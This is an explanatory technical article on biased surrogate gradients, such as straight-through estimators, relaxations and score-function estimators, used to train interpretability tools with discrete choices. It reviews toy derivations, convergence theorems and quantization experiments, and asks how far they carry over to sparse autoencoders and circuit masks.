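# Biased surrogate gradients in interpretability tools with discrete bottlenecks

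## How a hard choice blocks the gradient, and what replaces it

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the field to 1980s work on how networks represent concepts. They name AI safety as a motive for many current studies, because researchers hope to detect and control dangerous behaviour by looking at the mechanism behind it. Several of the field's tools contain a discrete bottleneck, where values pass through a hard choice such as on or off. Standard training needs derivatives, and hard choices have no useful derivative. Researchers therefore train these tools with a surrogate gradient, a substitute for the missing derivative, and most surrogates are wrong on average.

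The first of three relevant kinds of tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites an activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent, whose activation value sets how much of that direction enters the sum. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Only a handful of latents should be active on any input, and the number of active latents is called L0. The hard choice is whether a latent is active or stays at zero.

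A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers believe carries out a given behaviour. One way to look for a circuit is to attach a mask, which gives every component a gate that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, and then train the gates so that only a few are set to 1 and the behaviour is preserved. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as a word's syntactic category. Most probes make no hard choice, but some do, such as those that must pick a few neurons to read and ignore the rest.

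### Why the derivative vanishes, and where it survives

Gradient descent trains a network by computing the derivative of the loss, a measure of error, with respect to each parameter, then moving each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by multiplying the derivatives of successive operations, from the loss back to the parameter, so a single zero factor makes the whole product zero.

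A step function produces that zero gradient. It equals 1 when its input is above zero and 0 otherwise, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Continuous data almost never land exactly on the jump. (Mathematicians say the derivative is zero "almost everywhere".) Early neural networks used such hard thresholds, and the field moved to smooth units to get usable gradients, according to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013).

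The original SAE design used the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero but no jump, and ordinary backpropagation can handle the kink. Problems arise with designs such as the JumpReLU, which outputs zero when $z$ is below a positive threshold and $z$ itself above it, so the output jumps at the threshold.

Averaging over data brings the derivative back. Take one latent with threshold $\theta$ and an input $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 2. If $z$ exceeds $\theta$, the latent fires and costs a fixed sparsity penalty of 1. Otherwise it stays silent, and the reconstruction error is $z^2$. For any particular $z$, nudging $\theta$ slightly changes nothing, since $z$ stays on the same side. But the expected loss, the average over all $z$, is a smooth curve:

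$$F(\theta) = \frac{2-\theta}{2} + \frac{\theta^3}{6}, \qquad F'(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\theta^2 - 1\right).$$

It has its minimum at $\theta = 1$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the slope is $-0.375$, so the threshold should rise, even though the slope for each individual example is zero. The slope comes entirely from examples that cross the threshold as it moves, and this contribution is called the boundary term. The factor $\frac{1}{2}$ is the density of data at the threshold, and $\theta^2 - 1$ is the change in loss when one example crosses. JumpReLU SAEs train their thresholds by estimating a boundary term of this kind.

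A programmer would soon notice that ordinary backpropagation returns nothing in that example, but a partly correct gradient is harder to spot. Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, gives a very simple case. There, $\epsilon$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the loss is $x$ if $\epsilon \le x$ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is $x^2$, with derivative $2x$, but the per-sample derivatives average only $x$ because they omit the boundary term, which contributes the other $x$. Sornwanee built the example to correct a published optimisation method that had overlooked this term. The error may have helped that method. In a one-variable case, exact descent on its surrogate loss could settle on a value that breaks the problem's constraint more than half the time, whereas the incomplete gradient pushes steadily towards the only permitted answer.

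Ignoring a model's jumps does not generally give the correct gradient. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) proved that for a broad class of models with jumps, the true gradient is the ordinary part plus an integral over the boundaries where the jumps occur. Its counterexample fits a normal distribution with adjustable mean $\theta$ to a distribution with a single jump by maximizing an objective. The jump is at a point that has probability zero, but it still changes the gradient. The ordinary part is $-\theta$, so gradient ascent using only this part stops at $\theta = 0$. The true gradient there is about $-4.2$, and the actual maximum is near $\theta = -1.45$.

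Standard software omits the term without warning. *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026), a study of camera calibration, states that automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate misses the term. It avoids the problem by treating the sharp printed edges of the calibration pattern as slightly blurred.

### Bias and variance

In practice, training estimates the gradient of the expected loss from a batch of examples, often with random sampling inside the network as well. The bias of the estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true gradient. Its variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. In their survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) prefer unbiased estimators because the standard convergence theory for gradient methods applies to them. High variance slows training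 because noisy estimates require smaller steps.

A gradient estimate with low variance can still be wrong. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022), a paper on robot control, adds Gaussian noise to the input of a step function and differentiates each sample. Every sample's derivative is exactly zero, so the measured variance is also zero. But the expected loss has a nonzero slope everywhere, so the estimate is wrong.

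### Three substitutes

A single random gate is enough to compare the families of substitute gradient. Let the gate output $h = 1$ with probability $p = \sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the parameter to train and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose $p = 0.5$, and the loss is 10 when the gate is open ($h = 1$) and 9 when it is shut ($h = 0$). The expected loss is $9 + p$, and its true derivative with respect to $a$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$.

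The straight-through estimator (STE) keeps the hard step in the forward pass but replaces its derivative with that of a smooth function in the backward pass. If that function is the sigmoid, the estimate for the gate is 0.25 times the slope of the loss with respect to $h$. If the loss is $9 + h$, the slope is 1 and the estimate, 0.25, is exact. If the loss is $9 + h^3$, its values at 0 and 1 are the same as before, so the true gradient is still 0.25, but the slopes there are 0 and 3, and the estimate averages 0.375. The STE therefore depends on how the loss curves between 0 and 1, although the gate never takes a value in between. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, state that the basic estimator is unbiased for linear functions. They also show that, for common discrete variables, no estimator that multiplies the slope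 of the loss by a weight can be exact for every differentiable loss.

The straight-through estimator is older than its name. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) trace it to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s, a single layer of threshold units whose learning rule amounts to replacing the step function's derivative with that of the identity function, a constant 1. Geoffrey Hinton extended the idea to networks with several layers in a 2012 online course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. In the lecture on semantic hashing, which turns a document into a short binary code, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues train a code layer of 30 units. In one version of the method, each unit randomly outputs 0 or 1 in the forward pass, and the backward pass treats the unit as if it had output its probability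 instead. A year later, Bengio, Léonard and Courville credited Hinton's course and gave the estimator its present name. They preferred the cruder variant, which uses a constant 1 and leaves out the sigmoid derivative, because it gave better results.

Bengio and colleagues called the estimator "clearly" biased, but said it has the right sign for a single layer of units and may lose it with more layers. They gave no proof, and even the single-layer claim needs a condition, for example that the loss only rises or only falls as the unit's output goes from 0 to 1. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the name is now used for two different things, a crude constant derivative for any hard function and an approximation derived from a probability model of random binary units. The choice of stand-in matters a good deal. Yin and colleagues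 proved that in one small network some choices converge where the identity does not.

A relaxation changes the forward pass too. During training, the gate outputs a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7, and a temperature setting controls how closely these numbers cluster near 0 and 1. Backpropagation then works normally, but it follows the gradient of a different problem, one in which gates can be partly open. The gates must eventually be rounded to 0 or 1, and the resulting change in performance is the discretization gap. Lowering the temperature brings the soft problem closer to the hard one but increases the variance of the gradient. Gumbel-Softmax, the best-known relaxation, has this trade-off.

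The high variance of a steep soft step can also go unnoticed. As the step gets steeper, more of its gradient sits in a narrow window that few samples hit. Suh and colleagues describe the extreme case, an estimate that is almost always 0 and very rarely enormous. If it equals 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand and 0 otherwise, its average is 1, yet a batch of 100 draws has a 90 per cent chance of containing only zeros. The estimator is unbiased, but a typical batch shows a gradient of zero and no variance.

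Score-function estimators need no derivative of the hard step, or of anything after it. They sample a choice, measure the resulting loss, and make low-loss choices more likely. For a binary gate the estimate is $(h - p)$ times the loss, which Bengio and colleagues proved unbiased. The method is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the numbers above, it yields $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ when the gate opens and $-0.5 \times 9 = -4.5$ when it shuts. The average is the correct gradient, 0.25, but each estimate is around twenty times too large and half have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the loss removes the noise completely in this toy case. With thousands of gates, each gate's estimate also picks up the effects of all the others, which no constant can cancel. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give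 Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, still call REINFORCE "notoriously noisy".

Early experiments did not settle whether bias or high variance is worse. Bengio and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 2,000 gates, about 10 per cent of which were meant to be open at a time. The straight-through version misclassified 1.39 per cent of the test digits. The unbiased version misclassified 1.89 per cent and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for its gates than for the rest of the network. This was one small comparison, and two years later *MuProp* (2015) reported that a new unbiased method with lower variance clearly beat the straight-through estimator on certain tasks.

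### Where the hard choice sits

| Tool | Hard choice | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a learned threshold (JumpReLU) | Does this latent exceed its threshold? | Straight-through estimator for the threshold |
| SAE with a fixed budget (TopK) | Is this latent among the K largest? | None; ordinary gradients through the K winners, with no boundary term |
| Circuit mask | Does this component stay in the model? | Relaxation or straight-through estimator |
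| Probe with a hard selection step | Does the probe read this neuron? | Relaxation or straight-through estimator |

The TopK row shows that a tool can use no surrogate and still have an incomplete gradient. TopK's selection step is discontinuous, and the gradient from backpropagation leaves out the effect of latents entering or leaving the top K.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Someone who asks whether a tool trained this way comes with guarantees could have any of four claims in mind.

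The weakest is convergence, meaning that training settles down instead of wandering or diverging. For unbiased gradient estimates, this follows from standard theory under fairly mild conditions. The STE needs a separate argument because its substitute is generally not the gradient of any function, as Yin and colleagues note, so training may not steadily lower any quantity.

Correctness means that training settles at a minimum of the objective its designers wrote down. Lee and colleagues' bell-curve example converges, but to the wrong value. Similarly, in Suh and colleagues' control problems, biased and unbiased estimators ended up in different local minima, and more training would not have led them to the same one. An unbiased gradient protects only partly against this, since training with one can also stop at a poor local minimum.

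Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model under study computes. Researchers test it by intervening, for example by switching off everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. An explanation can be optimal for its training loss and still be unfaithful. The loss of a typical SAE rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, and a dictionary could be the best possible on both counts while containing directions that the model never uses. A badly biased training run can also end in a faithful circuit, and researchers can check this directly because an intervention on a finished mask gives the same result whichever gradient produced the mask.

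Completeness means that the finished tool includes everything relevant, with a latent for each concept the model has and every component that does the same job on other inputs. A safety team that wants to rule out hidden deceptive reasoning needs completeness, but it is the hardest property to test, because intervening on the parts a tool identifies gives little information about parts it never found. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Training can cause such omissions. In 2013, Bengio and colleagues raised a concern about units that become inactive on nearly all inputs. Such a unit receives almost no gradient, so it tends to stay inactive for a very long time, even if it would be useful to the network.

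## Binary networks where straight-through training provably converges

Most theorems about the straight-through estimator come from research on quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to a few bits so that the network can run on small devices such as phones. At very low precision, engineers get better accuracy by training with the rounding in place, which they call quantization-aware training. Activation quantization rounds the units' outputs, and weight quantization rounds the trained parameters. An SAE's threshold resembles activation quantization because the latents that fire depend on the input.

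### A network with one filter

The fullest analysis of activation quantization is still that of Yin and colleagues, who chose a network small enough to solve with pen and paper. Its input is a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$ with $m$ rows, which one can picture as $m$ patches of an image. The network multiplies each row by the same filter $\mathbf{w}$, outputs 1 if the product is positive and 0 otherwise, and adds up the results with weights $\mathbf{v}$:

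$$y(\mathbf{Z}; \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^m v_i\, \sigma(\mathbf{Z}_i^\top \mathbf{w}), \qquad \sigma(x) = 1 \text{ if } x > 0, \text{ else } 0.$$

The entries of $\mathbf{Z}$ are independent standard Gaussians. The target outputs $y^*$ come from a planted network of the same form, with hidden weights $\mathbf{v}^*$ and $\mathbf{w}^*$ that training should recover. The loss is half the squared difference between $y$ and $y^*$.

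The expected loss $f(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w})$ has a true gradient almost everywhere. The step function ignores the length of $\mathbf{w}$, so the loss depends on $\mathbf{w}$ only through the angle $\theta$ between $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}^*$. The true gradient with respect to $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{w}} = -\frac{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{v}^*}{2\pi \|\mathbf{w}\|}\, \mathbf{u},$$

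where $\mathbf{u}$ is the unit vector at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$ on the side of $\mathbf{w}^*$. If $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}^*$ roughly agree, following this gradient downhill turns the filter towards the planted one.

Since $\sigma'$ is zero on single examples, training uses what Yin and colleagues call the coarse gradient, which is the ordinary chain rule with $\sigma'$ replaced by the derivative $\mu'$ of some other function:

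$$\mathbf{g}_\mu = \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{Z}_i\, v_i\, \mu'(\mathbf{Z}_i^\top \mathbf{w})\, (y - y^*).$$

They compare three choices of $\mu$. The identity has slope 1 everywhere. The ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The clipped ReLU, $\min(\max(x, 0), 1)$, has slope 1 only between 0 and 1. The output weights $\mathbf{v}$ need no surrogate because the loss is smooth in them.

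Their Theorem 1 assumes Gaussian inputs, a planted network and unlimited data, so each step uses the exact expected coarse gradient. It also assumes a small enough learning rate and a filter whose length never falls below a fixed positive number. Then training with the ReLU or clipped-ReLU surrogate lowers the expected loss at every step, from any starting point, and converges to a saddle point or a local minimum. The identity surrogate has neither property near certain local minima if $m > 1$ and the entries of $\mathbf{v}^*$ do not sum to zero. The Gaussian assumption can be relaxed slightly, to allow any rotationally symmetric distribution.

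Besides the planted solution, the loss can have a bad local minimum where $\mathbf{w}$ points exactly opposite to $\mathbf{w}^*$. With two patches and $\mathbf{v}^* = (1, 0)$, this minimum is at $\mathbf{v} = (-\frac{1}{3}, \frac{2}{3})$ and has a loss of $\frac{1}{6}$, against 0 for the planted solution. The ReLU coarse gradient is zero there, so training can stop with the filter reversed. The identity coarse gradient has a length of about 0.089 at the same point, so training cannot stop there, and a step against this gradient pushes $\mathbf{w}$ towards $\mathbf{w}^*$. The identity coarse gradient does vanish at the planted solution, so its failure in this network is that it does not settle at the bad minimum. Theorem 1 guarantees convergence, but not to the planted solution.

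### Why a wrong gradient can still go downhill

Suppose training moves the filter by $-\eta \mathbf{g}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf{g}$ is the average coarse gradient. If the true gradient $\nabla f$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$f(\mathbf{w} - \eta \mathbf{g}) \le f(\mathbf{w}) - \eta\, \langle \mathbf{g}, \nabla f \rangle + \frac{L \eta^2}{2} \|\mathbf{g}\|^2.$$

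The middle term is the progress. It lowers the loss whenever the inner product $\langle \mathbf{g}, \nabla f \rangle$ is positive, which means that the coarse and true gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. The coarse gradient can have the wrong length and point well off the true direction and still pass this test. For the ReLU surrogate, Yin and colleagues calculate

$$\langle \mathbf{g}, \nabla f \rangle = \frac{\sin\theta}{2(\sqrt{2\pi})^3 \|\mathbf{w}\|}\, (\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{v}^*)^2,$$

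which is never negative.

Positive correlation is not quite enough, though, because the identity has it too. In fact its inner product is exactly twice as large as the ReLU's. The trouble comes from the last term of the inequality. As the filter approaches the bad minimum, $\sin\theta$ goes to zero and the progress goes with it, while the identity coarse gradient keeps its length of about 0.089. At any fixed learning rate, the last term eventually outweighs the progress and the loss starts to rise. The proof therefore needs a second condition, with some constant $A$:

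$$\|\mathbf{g}\|^2 \le A \left( \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{v}} \right\|^2 + \left\langle \mathbf{g}, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{w}} \right\rangle \right).$$

This means the coarse gradient must shrink to zero as the remaining progress does. The ReLU and clipped ReLU satisfy this condition, but the identity does not, because the ratio of the inequality's two sides goes to infinity. Close alignment between a surrogate gradient and the true one, measured partway through training, is therefore weak evidence that training will converge.

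*Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (Long, Yin and Xin, 2020) proves a similar result for a classification task with multi-bit activations. The surrogate can be the derivative of any function that is zero for negative inputs and rises with at least some fixed positive slope for positive ones. Training then converges, and the resulting network classifies the data perfectly. The data need not be Gaussian but must satisfy other structural conditions. The clipped ReLU is flat above 1, so the result does not cover it, even though it did best in experiments on deeper networks.

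### Deeper networks and runs that leave good minima

Yin and colleagues tested the three surrogates on image classifiers with 2-bit or 4-bit activations and full-precision weights. LeNet-5, the shallowest, classified MNIST digits. VGG-11 and ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each run started from an already trained full-precision network. The validation accuracies, in per cent, were:

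| Network | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
| LeNet-5 | 4 | 98.98 | 99.32 | 99.24 |
| VGG-11 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

The choice of surrogate hardly matters on LeNet-5, but on ResNet-20 with 2-bit activations it makes a difference of more than 40 points. The ReLU surrogate, which Theorem 1 covers in the small network, does almost as badly there as the identity. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good surrogate should match the quantized activation at its extremes. Once a quantized activation reaches its highest level, increasing its input further doesn't change its output. The clipped ReLU passes no gradient there, whereas the ReLU and the identity still do.

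The identity surrogate's poor final accuracy could have come from never reaching a good minimum, so one experiment started it at one. Training continued with the identity surrogate from the 4-bit ResNet-20 weights that the ReLU and clipped-ReLU runs had reached, at a tiny learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Training loss and validation error both rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the data). After another 200 epochs at the normal learning rates, the runs ended at a much worse minimum. The loss surface does not depend on the surrogate, so the good minimum was still there and the coarse gradient led away from it. With 2-bit activations, the ReLU surrogate also drifted away from good minima, but more slowly.

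Yin and colleagues explain these runs with the mechanism in their theorem, a coarse gradient that does not vanish at a minimum. That is plausible, but their proof does not cover deep networks. In the small network, training with the identity surrogate moves away only from the bad minimum, and nobody has proved when it will move away from good minima in a deep network.

### Finite data, and data that are not Gaussian

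With a finite training set, the average loss is again flat between jumps. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, asked how many samples straight-through training needs in this setting. They kept the one-filter network with Gaussian inputs, fixed $\mathbf{v}$ at its true value, and made the weights binary too, with each of the $n$ entries of $\mathbf{w}$ equal to $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$. The algorithm uses the coarse gradient to update a real-valued shadow copy of each weight, and the network uses only the copy's sign.

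They prove that with $N$ samples the coarse gradient is close to $c(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}^*)$ for a positive constant $c$, with an error of order $\sqrt{n/N}$ in each entry. Where an entry of $\mathbf{w}$ has the correct sign, the gradient is therefore only this error. Where the sign is wrong, the gradient also has a term of size $2c/\sqrt{n}$ that pushes the entry back towards the correct sign. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the largest error to the size of this term. If $\rho$ is below $\frac{1}{5}$, the shadow weights start at zero and the learning rate is constant, then an entry has the wrong sign for only one step at a time, with at least $(1 - 2\rho)/\rho$ correct steps before the next wrong one. With $\rho = 0.1$ that is at least eight correct steps between wrong ones, so the average of the weights over training has the correct sign in every entry. Since $\rho$ is proportional to $n/\sqrt{N}$,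 the number of samples must grow as $n^2$ to keep $\rho$ fixed.

The current weights are harder to control than their average because all $n$ signs must be right at once. The proof requires on the order of $n^4$ samples, although roughly $n^2$ was enough in simulations. Even with that many samples, the theorem guarantees only that training visits the correct weights infinitely often. If the labels contain noise, then with a probability of roughly one half or more, training also leaves them infinitely often, in which case whether a run ends on the correct weights depends on when it stops.

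The Gaussian assumption matters in practice. Jeong and colleagues repeated the recovery experiment with inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and with coin flips coded as 0 and 1. Success rates stayed low and did not improve with more samples. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation largely fixed this. Normalized coin flips take the values $-1$ and 1, which is far from Gaussian, so centring the data probably matters more here than the exact shape of its distribution. The team saw the same effect in a small MNIST classifier with binary weights and activations in its convolutional layers. Training accuracy stalled at around 30 per cent without normalization and reached about 96 per cent when they normalized both the inputs and the intermediate features.

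Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies generalization, meaning how well the trained network does on new data, without assuming Gaussian inputs or a planted network. But the analysis covers only a very restricted algorithm, with the identity surrogate, fixed output weights, a hinge loss (a standard loss for two-class problems) and first-layer weights that all start at zero. With this initialization, every unit's weights remain a multiple of one shared vector, so the network is a linear classifier at any width, and its training rule is Rosenblatt's perceptron rule.

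This lets Ying use standard theory. Suppose some linear classifier separates the two classes with a margin $\gamma$, and no input is longer than $R$. After one pass through $n$ examples, a classifier picked at random from the training run has an expected error of at most $R^2/(\gamma^2 n)$. For $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1 per cent. The proof does not give the same bound for the last classifier, which is the one people normally keep. When the classes are not separable, Ying bounds a convex loss that training turns out to minimize, rather than the network's own loss.

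The identity surrogate fails in Yin and colleagues' network but works in Ying's, where only one layer is trained and the network is effectively linear. Whether a surrogate works therefore depends on the network and loss it is used with.

### Rounded weights and oscillation

When weights are rounded, averaging over data does not smooth the loss, because a weight crosses its threshold for every example at once. The expected loss is a step function of the shadow weight, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* that it is unclear what "bias" means for ordinary weight quantization. The network uses only the rounded value, so comparing gradients for the shadow weight can mislead.

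Straight-through training has a different problem here, which they demonstrate with a single weight. Suppose the allowed values are 0 and 1 and the ideal value is 0.7. While the shadow weight is above 0.5, the network uses 1, which is 0.3 too high, and the STE pushes the shadow weight down at a rate proportional to 0.3. Once the shadow weight drops below 0.5, the network uses 0, and the STE pushes it up at a rate proportional to 0.7. The shadow weight therefore oscillates around 0.5, and the network uses 1 about 70 per cent of the time. Lowering the learning rate makes the oscillations smaller but no less frequent. The value the network uses averages about 0.7, but at any given moment it might be 0, which is further from the ideal value than 1 is.

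*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) analyzes straight-through training in a linear regression with quantized weights and inputs, where the data are Gaussian and the true weights are known. Assuming that the learned weights spread evenly in all directions other than the true one, training follows a deterministic equation when the number of dimensions is very large. The equation predicts a long plateau and then a sharp drop in error, and its curves closely matched simulations with 900 weights. The quantizer's range affects how long the plateau lasts.

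In their formula for the end of training, rounding the weights adds an error proportional to $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$ as the learning rate goes to zero, where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring levels and $p$ is the ideal weight's position between them, from 0 to 1. At $p = 0.7$ this is $0.21\Delta^2$, more than twice the unavoidable $0.09\Delta^2$ that would remain if every weight stayed at the nearer level. Straight-through training settles only in a statistical sense, because the weights keep hopping between levels, and a smaller learning rate does not remove the extra error.

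Oscillation also occurs in full-size networks. Nagel and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with 3-bit weights on labelled photographs from ImageNet. About 5 per cent of the weights were still oscillating at the end of training. Validation accuracy was 65.0 per cent, and it rose to 69.5 per cent once they recomputed some running averages that the oscillation had corrupted. A direct search over the two options for each oscillating weight brought it to 70.1 per cent, so the plain run had missed a better solution that differed only in those weights. Freezing weights during training when they oscillated too often gave 70.3 per cent.

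Some researchers see a benefit in the hopping. Jeong and colleagues point out that it keeps training from getting stuck, since an algorithm that rounded its weights after every small step and kept no shadow copy would never move. Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, added a penalty to cause oscillation. On two image classifiers, their method matched the accuracy of quantization-aware training at 3 bits or more, and it stayed close to full-precision accuracy at bit widths above the one they had trained for. These findings are compatible with Nagel's, because a network whose weights hopped during training may tolerate rounding well even if its final weights are somewhat arbitrary. The arbitrariness matters more in an interpretability tool, because researchers interpret the individual choices.

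### Whether a better surrogate helps

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain STE, usually with a slope that follows the staircase-shaped quantization function more closely. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) list 15 of them and argue that, for weight quantization, nearly all of this effort is unnecessary.

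A custom surrogate multiplies the gradient by a positive slope that depends only on where the shadow weight lies between two thresholds. The slope changes how fast the weight moves but not its direction. The rest of the network is affected only when the weight crosses a threshold, and the plain STE can reproduce those crossing times with a different learning rate and different starting positions. If the custom slope is 2 everywhere, doubling the learning rate is enough. With Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradient sizes, the extra factor cancels without any adjustment. The theorems of Schoenbauer and colleagues require a small learning rate and a slope that never reaches zero. Clipped surrogates break the slope condition, although the researchers argue that the conclusion still holds for them.

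Their experiments replaced a popular custom surrogate with the plain STE in networks with 2-bit weights. On MNIST, trained without Adam, 98.3 per cent of the final rounded weights were identical. On ImageNet, with the much larger ResNet50, only 68.9 per cent were identical, yet validation accuracy differed by just one point. For comparison, keeping the same surrogate and raising the learning rate by 1 per cent gave 75.6 per cent agreement. So the surrogate barely affects how well the network performs. But in a large network even a trivial change to training moves about a quarter of the weights to a different level, so equal performance is poor evidence that two runs produced the same discrete values.

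The 40-point gap on ResNet-20 is consistent with these results because it concerns activations. An activation's distance from its threshold varies across examples, so changing the surrogate changes how much each example contributes to the gradient. Rescaling the weights cannot undo this change. Schoenbauer and colleagues state that activation surrogates cannot be equated with the STE.

### The assumptions set against interpretability tools

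An SAE's training differs from these settings in at least four ways. Its dictionary is usually overcomplete, with more latents than the activation vector has entries, and all the latents are trained at once. Language-model activations are not Gaussian. There is no planted truth, since nobody knows of a correct dictionary that generated the activations. Training usually uses Adam. The table shows whether each result holds under these conditions.

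| Result | Overcomplete dictionary | Non-Gaussian activations | No planted truth | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues: descent and convergence | Fails: one shared filter | Fails: inputs must look the same in every direction | Fails | Fails: plain gradient descent with unlimited data |
| Long and colleagues: perfect classification | Fails: labelled classes, no reconstruction | Partly holds: structured, bounded data | Partly holds: the network must be able to fit the labels perfectly | Fails: plain coarse gradient steps |
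| Jeong and colleagues: number of samples | Fails: one binary filter | Fails, though normalization helped in experiments | Fails | Fails: plain coarse gradient steps |
| Ichikawa and colleagues: training dynamics | Fails: linear regression | Partly holds: they state that bounded moments suffice | Fails | Fails: plain steps, each example used once |
| Ying: generalization | Fails: equivalent to one linear classifier | Holds for bounded inputs | Holds | Fails: perceptron steps |
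| Schoenbauer and colleagues: equivalence of surrogates | Holds for any architecture, but only for thresholds on weights | Holds | Holds | Holds at small learning rates |

Every convergence or generalization theorem in the table has at least two assumptions that an SAE violates. Training can still work without the proof. Yin and colleagues' experiments used photographs, finite data and momentum, all outside Theorem 1, and the clipped ReLU still did well. But the ReLU surrogate collapsed on ResNet-20 in the same experiments, so the theorems are a poor guide to which surrogate will work in a new setting.

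The equivalence result holds up best, but it only compares one surrogate with another and does not guarantee that either finds a good solution. It does not cover SAE thresholds, which act on activations rather than weights, but it does cover one kind of circuit mask. A gate that opens whenever a trained score exceeds a fixed threshold is mathematically a one-bit weight, so replacing its surrogate should change little. Such a gate can oscillate for the same reason a rounded weight does, moving a borderline component in and out of the circuit for as long as training continues.

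## Sampled discrete variables and the size of the bias

If a gate opens at random and training adjusts only its probability of opening, the expected loss is a smooth function of that probability, even for a single example, so the true gradient exists. In small problems, researchers can compute it exactly and measure how far each surrogate gradient is from it. Most of this work comes from research on discrete latent variables, which are on-off or multiple-choice values that a network samples while it runs.

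### One gate, worked through

Let a gate $b$ equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be $f(b) = (b - 0.45)^2$. The loss is 0.3025 when $b = 1$ and 0.2025 when $b = 0$, so the expected loss is $0.2025 + 0.1p$. Its gradient in $p$ is $f(1) - f(0) = 0.1$ for every $p$, so $p = 0$ minimizes the expected loss.

The STE samples the gate and uses the slope $f'(b) = 2(b - 0.45)$, which is 1.1 when the gate is open and $-0.9$ when it is shut. On average this gives

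$$1.1p - 0.9(1-p) = 2p - 0.9.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the average is 0.1, which is correct. At $p = 0.2$ it is $-0.5$, so training raises a probability that it should lower. At $p = 0.45$ it is zero, and training converges to this value from either side. The expected loss there is 0.2475, compared with the best possible 0.2025.

The error comes from using a slope in place of a finite difference. When the gate is shut, the slope of $-0.9$ means that opening it slightly would lower the loss. But the gate can only open fully, which raises the loss because it overshoots the target of 0.45 by more than the shut gate falls short of it. For this loss, the STE's average gradient, $2p - 0.9$, is the derivative of $(p - 0.45)^2$, the loss of a gate held partly open at $p$. On average, the STE therefore optimizes $p$ as if the gate could be 45 per cent open.

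Rounding can hide the mistake. If the finished tool keeps a gate open only when $p$ exceeds 0.5, then a gate at 0.45 is shut, which is correct. Rounding also gives the correct answer for one gate with any quadratic loss that curves upwards, because the STE's average is the true gradient plus a positive multiple of $p - 0.5$.

With several gates, rounding may not help. Suppose three gates are interchangeable and exactly one should be open, with the loss $(b_1 + b_2 + b_3 - 1)^2$. The average STE gradient for each gate is $2(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 1)$, which is zero whenever the probabilities sum to 1. From equal starting values, the average update moves each probability to $\frac{1}{3}$. Rounding then shuts all three gates, giving a loss of 1 when the minimum is 0. Under the true gradient, any small lead one gate has grows until that gate is open and the others are shut. Redundant components in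 a circuit mask could create the same situation.

### When straight-through is a sound approximation

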